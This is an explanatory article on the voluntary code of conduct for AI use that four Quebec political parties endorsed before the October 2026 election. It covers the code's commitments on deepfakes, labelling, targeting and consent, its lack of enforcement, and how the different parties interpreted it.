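# The Code of Conduct on AI Endorsed by Quebec's Political Parties in 2026

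## How the code came about

On 24 August 2026, six weeks before a general election in the Canadian province of Quebec, four political parties endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Three university researchers had written it for two Montreal institutes, IVADO and CEIMIA, which published it in October 2025. IVADO (2026) named the signatories as the Coalition avenir Québec (CAQ), then in government, the Quebec Liberal Party (PLQ), the Parti Québécois (PQ) and Québec solidaire (QS). The province's fifth main party, the Conservative Party of Quebec (PCQ), did not sign.

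The code's commitments fall under four headings: transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. Among other things, parties that endorse it make a legally non-binding promise not to use AI to produce or spread content likely to mislead voters.

### The parties and the election

Quebec's legislature, the National Assembly, has a single chamber. Each electoral district elects the candidate with the most votes, so a party's share of the seats can differ widely from its share of the vote. A June 2026 law raised the number of seats from 125 to 127, according to *Coups d'œil parlementaires* (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026), the Assembly library's review of that year's sittings. The CAQ had governed since 2018, first under François Legault and then, after he resigned on 15 April 2026, under Christine Fréchette.

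| Party | Position | Leader in the campaign | Seats at dissolution | Seats won on 5 October | Endorsed the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | Centre-right, nationalist, not seeking independence | Christine Fréchette | 79 | 0 | Yes |
| PLQ | Centrist, for staying in Canada | Charles Milliard | 18 | 40 | Yes |
| PQ | For an independent Quebec | Paul St-Pierre Plamondon | 7 | 59 | Yes |
| QS | Left-wing, also for independence | Ruba Ghazal (co-spokesperson) | 11 | 9 | Yes |
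| PCQ | Right-wing, for a smaller state | Éric Duhaime | 1 (counted as an independent) | 19 | No |

The figures for the old Assembly come from 98.5 Montréal's *Le Parti québécois formera le prochain gouvernement* (2026), which lists ten independents at dissolution, one of whom had gone over to the PCQ. The results are the election-night count in Planète 100.3's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026). The PQ won 28 percent of the vote and formed a minority government, five seats short of a majority. The PCQ won more than 20 percent. The CAQ won more than 13 percent, slightly more than QS, but lost all its seats. According to CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026), the result opened the way to an eventual third referendum on sovereignty.

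The outcome was awkward for the code. The four signatories still held most of the Assembly, with 108 of 127 seats, compared with 115 of 125 when it dissolved. But one of the two parties that had backed the code from the start no longer had any seats, and the one party that hadn't signed it was now the third largest. The new Assembly's first sitting was due on 1 December 2026, according to the National Assembly of Quebec's *Bills Introduced in the National Assembly*.

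### What parties do with AI

Campaigns were collecting data on voters, at the doorstep and online, long before ChatGPT was released. *Les utilisations politiques de l'IA au Canada* (Bartleman and Dubois, 2024) surveys how AI has since entered Canadian politics. Generative AI, which learns patterns from a large body of existing material and produces new text, images, video or speech on request, lets campaigns draft messages and adapt them quickly as circumstances change. Other programs search social media posts, polls and voting trends for patterns, work that human analysts once had to do. Bartleman and Dubois do not claim that their list is complete. They note that many uses stay private within companies and campaigns, and that some users hide them on purpose. This secrecy is a problem for any code that relies on parties to declare how they use AI.

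Chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, are easier to see. Some use no AI and return a fixed reply when a user types a certain keyword. Others use AI to interpret the question and compose an answer, so the same question can get different replies. The Ontario city of Markham launched a chatbot with IBM in 2022 to tell residents where and how to vote in municipal elections. Candidates have tried them too. Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat in Pennsylvania, used AI to contact voters, present her platform and gather their concerns.

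Campaigns can use AI to target messages, choosing or writing them for particular voters based on data about those voters. In *AI and Democracy*, the report that led to the code, Boine (2024) describes how this works using an invented candidate in a large city. The candidate hires a data firm, which surveys a representative sample of residents about their habits, worries and media use. Analysts then use AI to find patterns in the answers and divide the whole city into groups based on them. For example, people with one set of traits might care a great deal about the environment, while people with another set seldom vote. The firm designs and tests different advertisements for each group.

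The campaign team has to work out which group each voter belongs to. It uses the party's own software, which combines the official list of electors with other data the party has gathered. It can also buy missing data from data brokers, including likes, comments, petition signatures and subscriptions. The team links each voter to a telephone identifier, and a platform such as Facebook delivers the advertisement. Voters' reactions provide new data, which the team uses to make adjustments. Boine noted that a party in Quebec needs people's consent before it uses their personal information this way, but that data from people who consent also reveals a good deal about neighbours who have not.

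A deepfake (*hypertrucage* in French) is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Making one used to take skill and money, but by the time Boine wrote, a non-expert could do it in a few clicks, sometimes for free. The report's examples include deepfakes of a Slovak candidate talking to a journalist about buying votes and of a leader of Britain's Labour Party abusing staff. Social media users also passed off a genuine photograph of smoke over Gaza as AI-generated.

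The only Canadian case on Boine's list is also the closest to what a party code could govern, because it came from a candidate's own campaign. Anthony Furey, who was running for mayor of Toronto, used unlabelled AI images, including one of a dystopian city full of homeless people. Boine called these images deepfakes, but the city scene did not attribute false words to anyone. It therefore fits the narrower definition poorly, and a rule that covered only faked people would not apply to it.

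A label is a visible notice that a message was made with AI. A provenance mark is a technical feature that shows who issued a piece of content. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern in the image or sound that software can detect, or a signed record attached to the file. Both labels and provenance marks depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. Boine observed that a malicious producer with modest skills can train a private image generator that adds no watermark. A party has more reason to cooperate, since it gains if voters can tell its real advertisements from forgeries.

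### The institutes and their report

IVADO is a research and training consortium led by the Université de Montréal, with Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill University as partners. Government bodies and companies also belong to it. CEIMIA, the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence, runs applied projects in what it calls responsible AI and supports the experts of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body tied to the OECD. Élections Québec, an independent body, runs the province's elections and enforces its election law. IVADO and CEIMIA have no authority over elections.

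The two institutes began working together on AI and elections in the spring of 2024. They first produced *AI and Democracy*, a plain-language report based on the work of the researcher Claire Boine, which is dated 2024 but came out in January 2025. It covered the dangers of targeted messages, deepfakes and false information. Boine expected AI to do democracy far more harm than good in the short run, partly because the public agencies and civic groups that might put it to good use often lack the money or expertise. *AI and Democracy* also describes a small experiment from the summer of 2024, in which ChatGPT was asked which party leader was most likely to help Quebec succeed. It seemed to favour Legault, the premier at the time, when answering in French, but was more neutral in English. The report suggests this may be because human feedback had shaped the model's behaviour only in English.

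The report lists a common code of conduct for political parties in a table of possible remedies for targeted messages, alongside citizen monitoring of parties' targeting and public education campaigns. The chapter on deepfakes does not propose such a code. It covers bans, detection software, public awareness, watermarks and duties for online platforms, and describes a weakness in each. But Boine's remark about bans helps explain why someone might later write a code for parties. Outlawing political deepfakes would probably not stop foreign actors, who ignore the law anyway, but it should discourage their use in official campaigns. Parties are few, easy to identify and concerned about their reputations, so a promise might restrain them even if it would have no effect on an anonymous account abroad.

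In August 2026, IVADO presented the code as a way to combat disinformation and deepfakes and to strengthen public trust, but did not mention targeting, the problem that had first prompted the idea.

### Drafting and publication

Catherine Régis, Christian Gagné and Marc-Antoine Dilhac wrote the code. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and directs social innovation and international policy at IVADO. Gagné works on machine learning at Université Laval, and Dilhac is a philosopher at the Université de Montréal. Régis and Gagné hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the federal government funds. Régis also holds a chair from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency.

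According to IVADO (2025), the leadership of all five main parties, including the PCQ, was invited to comment on the text and help refine it. IVADO did not specify which parties accepted or what they changed. Because the PCQ was invited, its later absence from the list of signatories cannot be explained by a failure to ask for its input.

On 27 October 2025, the three authors and Sophie Fallaha, CEIMIA's executive director, argued for the code in an open letter in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* (listed in Régis, Gagné and Dilhac, 2025). The institutes published the code the next day. By then, the governing CAQ and QS, an opposition party from the other side of the political spectrum, had endorsed its principles.

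IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l'utilisation de l'IA* (2025), a proposal for a code of conduct on the use of AI, starts from the premise that communication by parties is essential to a living democracy, and that parties must know citizens and their concerns better to offer them good programmes. It holds that technology has greatly improved parties' ability both to communicate with citizens and to understand them. IVADO and CEIMIA therefore set out to regulate the use of AI in campaigns, which they regarded as legitimate, rather than to eliminate it.

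### The motion of March 2026

For five months, the code had two listed supporters. Then, on 21 March 2026, *La Presse* published a series by the journalist Charles Lecavalier on AI and elections, including a part on destabilised campaigns and annulled votes abroad. The people who wrote the code gave an interview for the series. On 24 March, the National Assembly adopted a motion on the code.

IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported that the members unanimously called on all parties represented in the Assembly to adhere to the code "without delay". A motion of this kind records the Assembly's wishes but creates no legal duty. In IVADO's account, it addressed only the parties and did not ask the government to legislate. The unanimity is a little odd, because the PLQ and the PQ both had members in the Assembly and neither party had yet endorsed the code.

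The motion concerned only parties represented in the chamber, and the PCQ had won no seats at the previous election, in 2022. Its one member at dissolution, Maïté Blanchette Vézina, had been elected for the CAQ and then switched parties. Unless she had switched by 24 March, the motion did not cover the PCQ.

Yet the PQ was ready to regulate the use of AI only if Duhaime agreed, according to a *La Presse* headline that Régis and colleagues reproduce from the day of the motion.

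The Assembly only made a request about parties' own use of AI, but that same spring it passed a binding law against the deceptive use of a person's identity or image. The minister of justice introduced the bill on 26 March, two days after the motion, and it became law on 12 June, according to Arbour and colleagues. It allows the heads of the consumer protection office and the financial regulator to order a person or business to stop using someone's likeness without consent, for example to sell a product.

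### The last two signatures

The motion called for action "without delay", but the code was announced exactly five months later, on 24 August. Legault resigned three weeks after the motion, and the change of government closed one session of the Assembly and opened another. The PLQ and the PQ finally joined the CAQ and QS in the August announcement. The PQ signed even though Duhaime had not agreed.

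The announcement came only a few days before the 39-day official campaign began. IVADO and CEIMIA offered the parties staff training and practical tools, including a guide from Université Laval on how to label the use of AI. The CAQ and QS had already had ten months to prepare, but any PLQ or PQ team that waited for the formal endorsement before starting its preparations had less than a week.

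## What the code commits a party to

The French original of the code is three pages long, with a preamble and twenty brief paragraphs of commitments under four headings. It covers political communication in general as well as election campaigns, and it has no end date, so the commitments continue after polling day.

The code does not ban AI outright. In the preamble, IVADO and CEIMIA accept that AI can benefit democracy and name three ways careless use could harm public debate: producing unreliable or false information, manipulating opinion with undetectable alterations, and targeting individual voters in ways that compromise their privacy. A party that endorses the code may still use AI to write speeches, design posters, answer questions and sort voters into groups. The CAQ also pledged to use no AI during the campaign, which the code does not require.

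IVADO announced no change to the text when the four parties endorsed it in August 2026, so they appear to have committed to the October 2025 proposal as written. The English version, IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI* (2026), dates from March. It contains the same commitments in the same order, but its wording differs from the French in places. In French, parties agree not to use AI to generate *and* disseminate messages that aim to deceive *and* manipulate voters. The English uses "or" in both places. This is stricter and probably closer to what the drafters meant, since they can hardly have wanted to let a party deceive voters as long as it did not also manipulate them. The code has no rule on which version prevails.

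### Transparency

Parties commit to obtaining people's consent when they collect the personal information that their AI systems use to target citizens and to write and deliver personalised messages. They must also respect existing privacy law, which the promise mostly restates. The wording covers only data collection, so it does not resolve the problem Boine raised about neighbours who have not consented. If an AI system infers from similar residents' concerns that someone worries about crime, the party could argue that it never collected that information from anyone, and no other clause covers such inferences.

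Voters also gain a modest right to an explanation. Anyone who receives a message that is both targeted and created by AI should be able to find out, in clear language, the general reasons why they received it. The party does not have to send the reasons with the message, and a page on its website would probably be enough. Both conditions must be met. If employees of the data firm in Boine's invented campaign had written the advertisements themselves, the recipients would have no right under the code to know why they saw them, even though AI had chosen who would see them.

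Two paragraphs of the code concern foreign companies. A party that uses a foreign AI provider or data broker to design and distribute political advertising commits to disclosing this explicitly, for example on its website. This could cover even drafting an advertisement with ChatGPT, because its maker, OpenAI, is American. Parties also "seek to avoid" foreign providers and brokers that do not respect Quebec's democratic values or its laws, including the Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. IVADO and CEIMIA supplied no list of such companies and no criteria for judging respect for democratic values, so each party must decide for itself.

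The labelling rule covers only political messages that an AI system generated and no human revised or approved. Parties promise to identify these messages clearly, whether they are text, video, image or sound. The French wording is *non révisés ni approuvés* ("neither revised nor approved"), so either step removes the need for a label. A campaign worker who reads an AI-written post and clicks "publish" has approved it. Because few campaigns would knowingly release a poster or video that nobody on staff had looked at, in practice the rule mainly affects automated systems, such as chatbots and software that writes and sends messages in bulk.

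In their summary on IVADO's web page for the project, however, Régis and colleagues describe the parties as pledging to "clearly label AI-generated content", with no exception for content that a person has checked. Anyone who read only the summary would expect a label on every AI-made poster. The summary better matches another promise in the code, to help develop and introduce a standardised, simple and easily recognisable label for AI-generated political messages. That promise also has no exception for human review, but it concerns a future system and has no deadline.

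One argument for the exception is that a person who approves a message takes responsibility for it. Another is that if parties had to label every text a chatbot helped to draft, the label might soon appear on most of what they publish and be of little use to voters. But campaign managers can approve a misleading image, and under the code it then needs no label.

The promise on provenance marks is broader, because the French text does not limit it to messages made with AI. Parties commit to using watermarks or other authentication marks to confirm the origin of their political messages. But a mark that confirms who issued a video does not necessarily show how it was made, so a party could mark an AI-generated scene as its own and leave viewers to assume it was filmed. The code names no technical standard, and it is unclear what would count as an authentication mark on a paper leaflet or in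 a radio advertisement.

### Responsible use

The code's central promise is that parties will not use AI for messages that aim to deceive and manipulate voters, whether through disinformation, misinformation or an intentional failure to check facts. The promise covers only messages with that aim, so the inclusion of misinformation is odd, since the word usually means false information that people pass on without knowing it is false. Similarly, a party breaks the promise if it deliberately leaves a doubtful claim unchecked, but not if an employee overlooks a statistic that a chatbot has invented.

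IVADO's publicity described the promise more loosely. In March 2026, IVADO said it covered "a failure to fact-check", without the word "intentional". In August, the English announcement and its French counterpart, IVADO's *Quatre partis politiques majeurs au Québec adhèrent au Code de bonne conduite* (2026), said the parties would refrain from producing or spreading misleading content *likely* to mislead voters. An outsider can judge from the content itself whether it is likely to mislead, but it is much harder to establish that a party aimed to deceive, because the party can always deny it.

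Parties also commit not to use AI to generate deepfakes that aim to deceive voters, so they may still make one as an obvious joke or an openly declared demonstration. The code describes deepfakes only as "images, videos or audio recordings" and does not mention people, so a realistic fake of a place or an event might count too. On that reading, Anthony Furey's AI picture of a dystopian Toronto would have broken the promise if he had wanted voters to take it for a photograph, but not if he had meant it as an illustration.

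Parties also promise to take care not to use AI to influence opinion through manipulation, provocation, cyberbullying or the exploitation of voters' vulnerabilities. Even a true message could break this promise, for instance if a party used AI to find recently bereaved people and play on their fear of hospitals. Without a definition, "provocation" could cover a good deal of ordinary campaigning.

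Parties also agree not to use AI to create fake social media accounts that increase the audience and impact of their messages. The promise does not cover fake accounts that volunteers set up and run by hand.

A party with its own chatbot agrees to direct users to official election information online instead of favouring the chatbot's answers. For someone asking where to vote, that presumably means the Élections Québec website, although the code does not name it. The clause sets no standard for how accurately the chatbot must describe the party's platform or a rival's. The labelling rule should still apply to the chatbot's replies, because nobody revises or approves them before users see them. The code applies only to parties, so it does not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

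Finally, parties commit to immediately removing any content that violates the code and to reporting to online platforms any fraudulent political content falsely attributed to them. They do not promise to publish a correction or to inform people who have already seen the offending content. Each party judges for itself whether its content violates the code, so it must remove content only if it admits a breach.

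### Security and governance

Parties commit to take active measures to protect their AI systems from data leaks, hacking and malicious use, and to promptly report attacks and disinformation campaigns against them to "the competent authorities". The code does not specify the measures or the authorities. A party that asks an outside chatbot to analyse its list of supporters takes such a security risk, but would have to decide for itself which precautions are sufficient.

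The parties propose creating a follow-up group (*groupe de suivi* in French, "monitoring group" in the English version) to reflect on how to implement the code and how to adapt Quebec's laws. Parties would also use it to share good practices and technical measures for cybersecurity. The code does not specify who would sit on the group, who would convene it or by when, and it gives the group no power to investigate a party. The parties also propose to begin a collective dialogue with online platforms about protecting elections.

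### Awareness and prevention

Parties commit to promoting the code internally so that candidates, representatives and activists know and understand it, and to training them in the risks that AI poses to elections. The French version calls the activists *militants*, which the English version translates as "volunteers". Including them matters because a campaign's least supervised messages often come from unpaid people. But parties do not guarantee that any of these people will follow the code.

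The parties also commit to encouraging AI literacy and critical thinking about online content among citizens generally. The code doesn't specify how much they must do, so a single post advising voters to be careful might be enough.

### How firm the promises are

The parties do not make all these promises with the same verb, and the English translation changes some of the differences.

| French verb | English version | Promises it introduces |
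|---|---|---|
| *s'engagent à* (commit to) | "undertake to", "commit to" | Consent for personal data; disclosure of foreign suppliers; provenance marks; no deceptive deepfakes; removal of offending content; security; staff training; AI literacy |
| *s'assurent que* (make sure that) | "shall ensure" | Labels on messages that no human revised or approved |
| *veillent à* (see to, take care to) | "shall ensure" | Access to the reasons for targeting; no manipulation, provocation or cyberbullying |
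| *s'entendent pour*, *conviennent de* (agree to) | "agree to" | No deceptive messages; no fake accounts; rules for party chatbots; help with a common label |
| *signaleront* (will report) | "shall promptly report" | Attacks and disinformation campaigns |
| *cherchent à éviter* (seek to avoid) | "shall seek to avoid" | Foreign suppliers that do not respect Quebec's values or laws |
| *proposent* (propose) | "propose" | The follow-up group; dialogue with platforms |

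Not every difference in wording between the rows is meaningful. The parties "commit" to disclosing their foreign suppliers but only "agree" not to deceive voters, and Régis, Gagné and Dilhac surely did not consider the disclosure more important. Nobody can enforce either promise, so the two verbs differ little in practice.

The bottom two rows use weaker verbs. A party that seeks to avoid a supplier can keep its word and still hire that supplier, provided it made some effort to find another. A party that proposes a follow-up group has arguably kept its word as soon as it endorses the code, whether or not the group ever meets. The first is the only promise about the character of a party's suppliers, and the second is the only one that would create a permanent body to look after the code.

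### Université Laval's guide to marking AI images

IVADO offered the parties a labelling guide from Université Laval. *Images générées ou modifiées par l'intelligence artificielle* (July 2026) sets rules for the university's own communications, teaching and research, and covers only images. The university also released an online tool that lets anyone add a notice to an image in a few clicks. Its announcement, *Identifier les images créées par l'IA pour préserver la confiance* (2026), links the tool to the coming Quebec campaign and to the code, to which the university's Institute for Intelligence and Data had contributed.

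The university requires a written notice on any image that AI has generated or substantially modified. Users may add a pictogram, but it cannot replace the words. Minor retouching, such as cropping or adjusting brightness, needs no notice as long as it does not change the meaning of the image.

Other requirements depend on the risk, which the university divides into three levels:

- For everyday, low-risk images, a written notice is enough.
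- For institutional, public or teaching use, the university also recommends keeping a basic record, such as the source image, the final version, the tool, what the user changed and who was responsible.
- For sensitive, scientific or documentary images, it expects users to keep that record and add the pictogram. They should also activate or preserve Content Credentials where the software allows it. This technology, based on a standard called C2PA, attaches information to a file about its origin and some of the changes made to it.

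The university forbids any AI image that viewers could take for real visual evidence, even if it carries a notice or provenance data. An AI image of an identifiable person generally requires that person's consent and a legitimate purpose, and it must not make anyone believe that the person did or said something that never happened. The university therefore does not allow removing a tattoo or a mask from someone in a photograph. It restricts, but does not always forbid, changes such as turning a disposable bottle into a reusable one to match an institution's values.

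A party that followed Université Laval's guide would label far more than the code requires. Under the guide, human approval is an extra check and does not remove the need for a notice. The university's main concern is also whether an image could mislead people, whatever its maker intended. However, the guide is an imperfect fit for a political party because it has no rules for text or audio, which the code's labelling rule covers. A party that took the guide's rule on consent literally also could not use AI to caricature a rival without the rival's consent.

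### Five invented cases

The following cases are invented. In each one, the party has endorsed the code.

If a party employee asks a chatbot for a speech on housing, rewrites half of the draft and gives it to the party leader, the party does not breach the code. It does not have to tell the audience about the chatbot, because a person revised the text. The same would be true if the employee had read and approved the draft without changing a word. If the speech contains a false figure on rents because of an honest oversight, that is not a breach, but leaving a suspicious figure unchecked because it helps the party probably is. The promise to disclose foreign suppliers concerns advertising, so it would not apply to the speech, but it could apply if the party used the same chatbot to turn the speech into an advertisement.

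In the second case, a party publishes an AI cartoon of a rival leader as a giant toddler stamping on the National Assembly. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, so the party is not trying to deceive and has not broken its promise on deepfakes. It does not need a label either, since someone on the party's staff approved the picture. The rival's best argument would be that the party had used AI to influence opinion through provocation or cyberbullying. One mocking cartoon seems a weak basis for that complaint, but a daily stream of AI images demeaning the rival's body would be a stronger one. Without definitions, the two parties could disagree in good faith about the limit.

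In the clearest breach of the five, a party makes a realistic video in which a rival leader seems to announce the closure of a regional hospital, and posts it without a label a week before the vote. The party has generated a deepfake to deceive voters and must remove it immediately. If the words "made with AI" stayed on screen throughout, and the rival really had proposed closing the hospital, the party could call the video a dramatisation and deny that it meant to deceive anyone. That defence would be weaker under the "likely to mislead" wording of IVADO's August announcement, because some viewers might overlook the label or see a copy with the label cropped out.

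As the victim, a rival that has also endorsed the code must alert the authorities if the video is part of a disinformation campaign, and report it to the platforms if it is circulating in the rival party's name. The rival cannot ask anyone to rule that the first party broke the code.

More of the commitments apply when a party automates its messaging. For example, a party's AI system might select 20,000 parents of young children from a database, write each of them a different text message about daycare and send the messages without anyone reading them. The party must have collected the parents' data with their consent. It must also identify the messages as AI-generated, make the general reasons for the selection available and use a mark that confirms where the messages came from. If the messages count as advertising and the AI provider or data broker is foreign, the party must disclose that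 the provider or broker is foreign.

A party could shorten this list with small changes in procedure. If an employee approves every message, the party no longer needs a label, but the parents can still find out why they were chosen. If an employee writes one message and AI only picks the recipients, the parents lose access to the reasons as well. The code does not specify whether approving a template, or reading 20 of the 20,000 messages and approving the rest unseen, counts as human approval. A party could decide that either does and omit the label, although no person had read most of the messages voters received.

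In the last case, a volunteer mistakes a fake recording of a rival leader for a real one and shares it from a personal account. A stranger made the recording, so the party has not used AI to generate anything. Sharing it does not amount to using AI either, even under the English wording, "generate or disseminate". The duty to remove content covers only violations of the code, so on a strict reading the party does not have to act. It also has no direct control over the volunteer's account.

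The party did promise to make the code known to its activists and to train them in the risks of AI. It has broken that promise if it never offered the volunteer any training. Otherwise, it has probably kept the code, even though the fake is still circulating. The same strict reading might excuse the party even if it knowingly shared the fake recording from its official account. Sharing it would clearly defeat the purpose of the code, but the promises cover what parties do with AI, and the party would only have passed on something someone else had made with it.

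### No penalties, complaints procedure or judge

The code contains no sanctions or complaints procedure, and it provides for no independent person or body to decide whether a party has breached it. Parties do not have to publish reports on their use of AI or keep records for later inspection. A voter who suspects a breach can write to the party, tell a journalist or alert a rival party, but the party itself decides how to respond.

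This leaves reputation as the main pressure on a party, and a breach harms its reputation only if other people find out. Outsiders can check some of the promises. A journalist can look for a list of foreign suppliers on a party's website, ask its chatbot where to vote, or examine its videos for provenance marks. Other promises depend on facts that only the party has. Without access to the party's files, it is difficult to establish how it obtained someone's data or what it hoped a misleading message would achieve. The exception for human approval is especially hard to police, because an outsider who sees an unlabelled AI image cannot tell whether an employee approved it, and the party can answer that somebody looked at it.

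*Quand l'IA s'immisce dans les élections* (Régis, 2025), a brief published eight months before the code, recommended four measures. Governments should update their election rules, for example by banning misleading AI-generated content, and parties should adopt a code of conduct. Electoral authorities should set up independent teams able to intervene when AI disrupts an election. Governments should also create an international group to safeguard elections, with protocols for dealing with interference across borders. The four parties' endorsement put only the code into effect. The follow-up group could discuss changes to the law, but its role would be advisory, and neither it nor the parties could give an electoral authority new powers without legislation.

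## How the five parties read the code

Nobody has the job of interpreting the code, so each party decides for itself what it has promised. In August 2026, IVADO published a statement from each of the four signatories, who disagreed on whether a party that endorses the code may use AI in its campaign. The PLQ wanted AI in politics to be transparent, responsible and secure. The CAQ said it would not use AI during the campaign, and QS thought every party should agree to do the same. The PQ promised to respect the code and did not mention its own use of AI. The PCQ had not signed and was not included in the announcement, but PCQ leader Éric Duhaime later defended using AI under human supervision.

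### Open but honest use

Catherine Régis, Christian Gagné and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who wrote the code, say in the preamble that IVADO and CEIMIA published that AI has an unequalled ability to enrich political life, because it spreads information faster and makes political messages more varied. At the launch in October 2025, IVADO said the code aimed to direct parties' use of AI "toward practices that benefit Quebecers". In March 2026, IVADO called AI a valuable tool for communicating with voters. The two institutes also released a short video that month, which covers deepfakes and targeted messages but presents responsible use of AI as good for democracy.

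They argue that parties have to explain their proposals to millions of people and find out what those people want, and that AI can help with both. A small party with no translation budget could use it to publish its platform in Spanish or Arabic, and a candidate could get through several thousand replies to a questionnaire in an afternoon. False information, manipulation and the abuse of personal data harm voters, but none of these requires AI. A ban on AI would therefore prevent harmless, useful work and still leave parties free to lie to voters without it.

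Diversifying messages is the most doubtful of the claimed benefits. It can mean bringing more ideas into public debate, but it can also mean writing a different advertisement for each group of voters, as Boine described in the report that led to the code. If a party promises lower taxes to one group and better services to another, both messages may be accurate, but few voters will see both. The drafters object to targeting that comes at the expense of privacy, but that objection does not help voters who consented to the use of their data and still saw only part of what the party was saying.

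In August, Régis said the endorsements would strengthen democracy's "immune system against malicious uses of AI". Sophie Fallaha, CEIMIA's executive director, praised the parties for agreeing to govern their use of AI, but neither she nor Régis suggested that the parties had agreed to stop using it.

Charles Milliard, the PLQ leader, came closest to the drafters' view. He was enthusiastic about AI in Quebec generally but wanted conditions on its use in politics. In the French original of his statement, also published by IVADO, he says Quebec should seize the possibilities of AI while demanding that its use in politics be transparent, responsible and secure. Such conditions make sense only if parties go on using AI. The English version, "We must fully embrace the opportunities it offers", is less restrained, and because its subject is "we" rather than Quebec, it sounds like a party planning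 to campaign with AI.

Pascal Paradis, the PQ's spokesperson on the reform of democratic institutions, said that democratic debate must rest on transparent, rigorous and truthful information, and that disinformation on social media, some of it made with AI, too often erodes trust in sources of information. By that standard, the truth of a message matters more than how a party made it. This puts the PQ nearer to the PLQ than to the CAQ, although Paradis neither praised nor renounced AI and did not say what his own party would do. He also did not blame other parties for the disinformation, and a code for parties can do little about others who spread it.

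### A campaign without AI

The CAQ made the strictest commitment of the five parties. Its director, Brigitte Legault, said the party had endorsed the code as soon as the institutes approached it, because of the values the code promotes, and had "therefore" committed to using no AI during the election campaign. The CAQ wanted a genuine and transparent campaign that would inform citizens.

Ruba Ghazal of QS said recent advances have made it difficult for people to tell a doctored image, a retouched video or a generated text from authentic content. She described an election campaign as a meeting of people, ideas and convictions, and "not a competition between algorithms".

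Ghazal said that "it was more than necessary for all parties to agree" not to use AI for electoral purposes. This could mean that the parties had agreed or that they still needed to, and the French phrase, *se mettent en accord*, is just as ambiguous. The parties had made no such agreement. The PCQ had signed nothing, and the code that the other four endorsed allows AI. Many readers would assume there was an agreement, though, because the sentence appeared in an announcement that four parties had endorsed a common code.

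Ghazal, who put generated text in the same list as doctored images, disagrees with the drafters. Régis, Gagné and Dilhac accept an AI-written text without a label if somebody has revised or approved it and the party isn't trying to deceive anyone. Ghazal sees a problem as soon as voters can no longer tell whether a person produced what they are reading. Someone who asks a candidate about the local hospital may want to know how well the candidate understands the problem, as well as what the party's policy is. A chatbot's answer could be accurate and reveal nothing about the candidate. Honest AI content may also help forgers, because a fake video is less likely to stand out once voters are used to synthetic videos from every party.

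A ban is also simpler to follow, because a volunteer does not have to judge whether a picture might mislead or whether a quick look at it counts as approval. A breach is easier to prove too, since a leaked chat log would be enough and nobody would need to show what the party intended.

The obvious reply is that politicians have always had help, and voters have never known how much of a speech the leader wrote. Ghazal could answer that a speechwriter is at least a person, with convictions and a reason for joining the campaign. Whether that matters to voters is partly a question of taste, and the code does not settle it.

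Neither Legault nor Ghazal defined AI, which is a practical problem because spam filters, automatic subtitles and translation programs all use it. Platforms such as Facebook also use it to decide who sees an advertisement, so a party that advertises there is arguably using AI indirectly. Legault presumably meant that the CAQ would not generate campaign material with AI, but her pledge was not limited to that.

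The code also has no end date, whereas the CAQ's pledge covered only the election campaign, so the party could have used AI to prepare its platform in July without breaking its word. Ghazal's phrase "for electoral purposes" would cover that preparation as well. She objected to AI in elections, not to AI as such, since QS's platform proposed a regulatory framework for the technology, according to *Élection québécoise 2026*, a comparison of the parties' digital promises by the Quebec cybersecurity organisation Hackfest.

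### When signatories disagree about what they signed

The code has rules for party chatbots, for labels on messages that no human has checked and for disclosing foreign AI suppliers. Parties that used no AI would need none of these, so the no-AI reading of the text must be wrong. Legault's "therefore" suggests that the CAQ's pledge followed from endorsing the code, but at most it followed from the values she saw in it. The pledge is best treated as a separate promise that voters could hold the CAQ to, but not the PLQ or the PQ.

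If an employee of each of the four signatories asked a chatbot to shorten a press release and then checked the result, none of the parties would have broken the code. The CAQ would have broken its own pledge, and QS would have done what its co-spokesperson said no party should do. The PLQ and the PQ would have broken no promise. A journalist who knew the code only through Ghazal's statement might still report that all four had broken their promises.

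This confusion matters because damage to a party's reputation is the only penalty for breaking the code, and that penalty works best when everyone knows what counts as a breach. A party accused of using AI can cite the text or Milliard, while its accuser can cite Ghazal. Voters who hear both may conclude that the code has no clear meaning and ignore later accusations, which would help a party accused of something serious, such as a deceptive deepfake.

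IVADO published the four statements together without commenting on the differences. It would have been awkward to correct a party for promising more than the institutes had asked, especially on the day of the announcement. If the parties set up the follow-up group they proposed in the code, it could agree on a common reading.

CAQ and QS, the two parties that read the code most strictly, were also the first to back it, in October 2025. The PLQ and the PQ, whose statements fit the text better, joined the following August. A party that does not expect to rely on AI may find such a code easier to endorse than a party with plans for AI, which would look more closely at what it would have to give up. But this is a guess based on only four parties, and the PQ had a different reason for waiting.

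### Duhaime's case for supervised use

Duhaime gave his view of AI on 2 October 2026, three days before the vote, after reporters asked about his book *Destination Autonomie*, published in April. Quebecor media outlets had run the book through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and reported that AI had written 62 percent of it, including the entire introduction, which carried the name of PCQ candidate Maïté Blanchette Vézina. The Canadian Press' *Quebec Conservative Leader Éric Duhaime admits to using AI to write book* (2026) reports that Duhaime called AI "a tool among others" and said that he had used it to structure his thoughts and that all the ideas were his own.

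He also acknowledged using AI in campaign materials, including for charts, a table of contents and the layout of the party's financial framework, and did not apologise for it. He argued that AI is "part of reality" but that people must supervise it, and that society has progressed thanks to technology and not in spite of it. This was consistent with his campaign, in which he had recommended AI as a way to cut bureaucracy. Hackfest describes the PCQ's digital platform as the most detailed of any party's and as mainly a plan for efficiency.

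In The Canadian Press's account, Duhaime did not mention the code or explain why the PCQ had not signed it. The code allows the uses of AI he admitted to, so they would not have prevented the party from signing. The table below compares the code with the no-AI position and with Duhaime's condition that a human must supervise AI. He stated that condition in an answer to reporters, not as a full policy, so the last column shows only what it would imply if it were a party's sole rule.

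| What a party does | The code | No AI in campaigns | Human supervision as the only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for charts and layout, which staff check | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Drafts a speech with a chatbot, and staff revise it | Allowed, no label needed | Not allowed | Allowed |
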